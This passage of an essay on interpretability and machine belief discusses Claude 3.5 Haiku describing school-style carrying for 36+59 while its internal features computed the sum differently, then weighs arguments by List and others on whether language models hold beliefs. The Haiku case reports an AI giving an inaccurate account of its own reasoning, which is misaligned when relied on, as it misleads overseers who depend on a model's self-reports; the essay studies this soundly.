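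Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 did not match its internal activity. When asked, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Internally, one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. The Anthropic researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data and learned to add by a separate process.

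An explanation can be false without being a lie, and people also give wrong accounts of why they did things, so an investigator shouldn't treat a stated motive as proof. Ward's test offers a partial check. If an agent seems to want a piece of information, the investigator can supply it in a controlled setting and see whether the agent stops looking.

List discusses a parallel problem with beliefs, the objection that a language model's answers needn't reflect stable internal states. The same model may give different answers to different users or when a question is reworded, and its outputs may simply be what fits the input statistically. If so, nothing in the model would play the role of a belief.

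In reply, List cites the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who argued in 2025 that whether AI systems have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". Training only rewards good predictions, but a system may predict better if it represents the world accurately, so states that work like beliefs could develop as a by-product. List also mentions a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, which found that language models had representations of place and time that stayed much the same when the wording of the prompt changed.

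The objection is a good argument against inferring a model's beliefs from its answers, but a weaker argument that the model has no beliefs. A system with a stable internal state can still give an unreliable answer, as Haiku did when it explained its arithmetic. However, finding a city's coordinates in a model's activity doesn't yet show that the model believes the city is there, because the model may not use them, just as finding a rhyme at the line break didn't show that Llama used it.

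An intervention could provide better evidence. Suppose researchers changed only a model's internal state for the location of Lisbon. If the model's answers about Lisbon's distance from Madrid, its time zone and the length of a flight there all changed to fit the same false location, that state would be doing much of what a belief does. If only the answer to "Where is Lisbon?" changed, the state would be closer to a stored phrase. The question is therefore partly empirical, but people still have to agree on how many of a belief's functions a state must perform to count as one.
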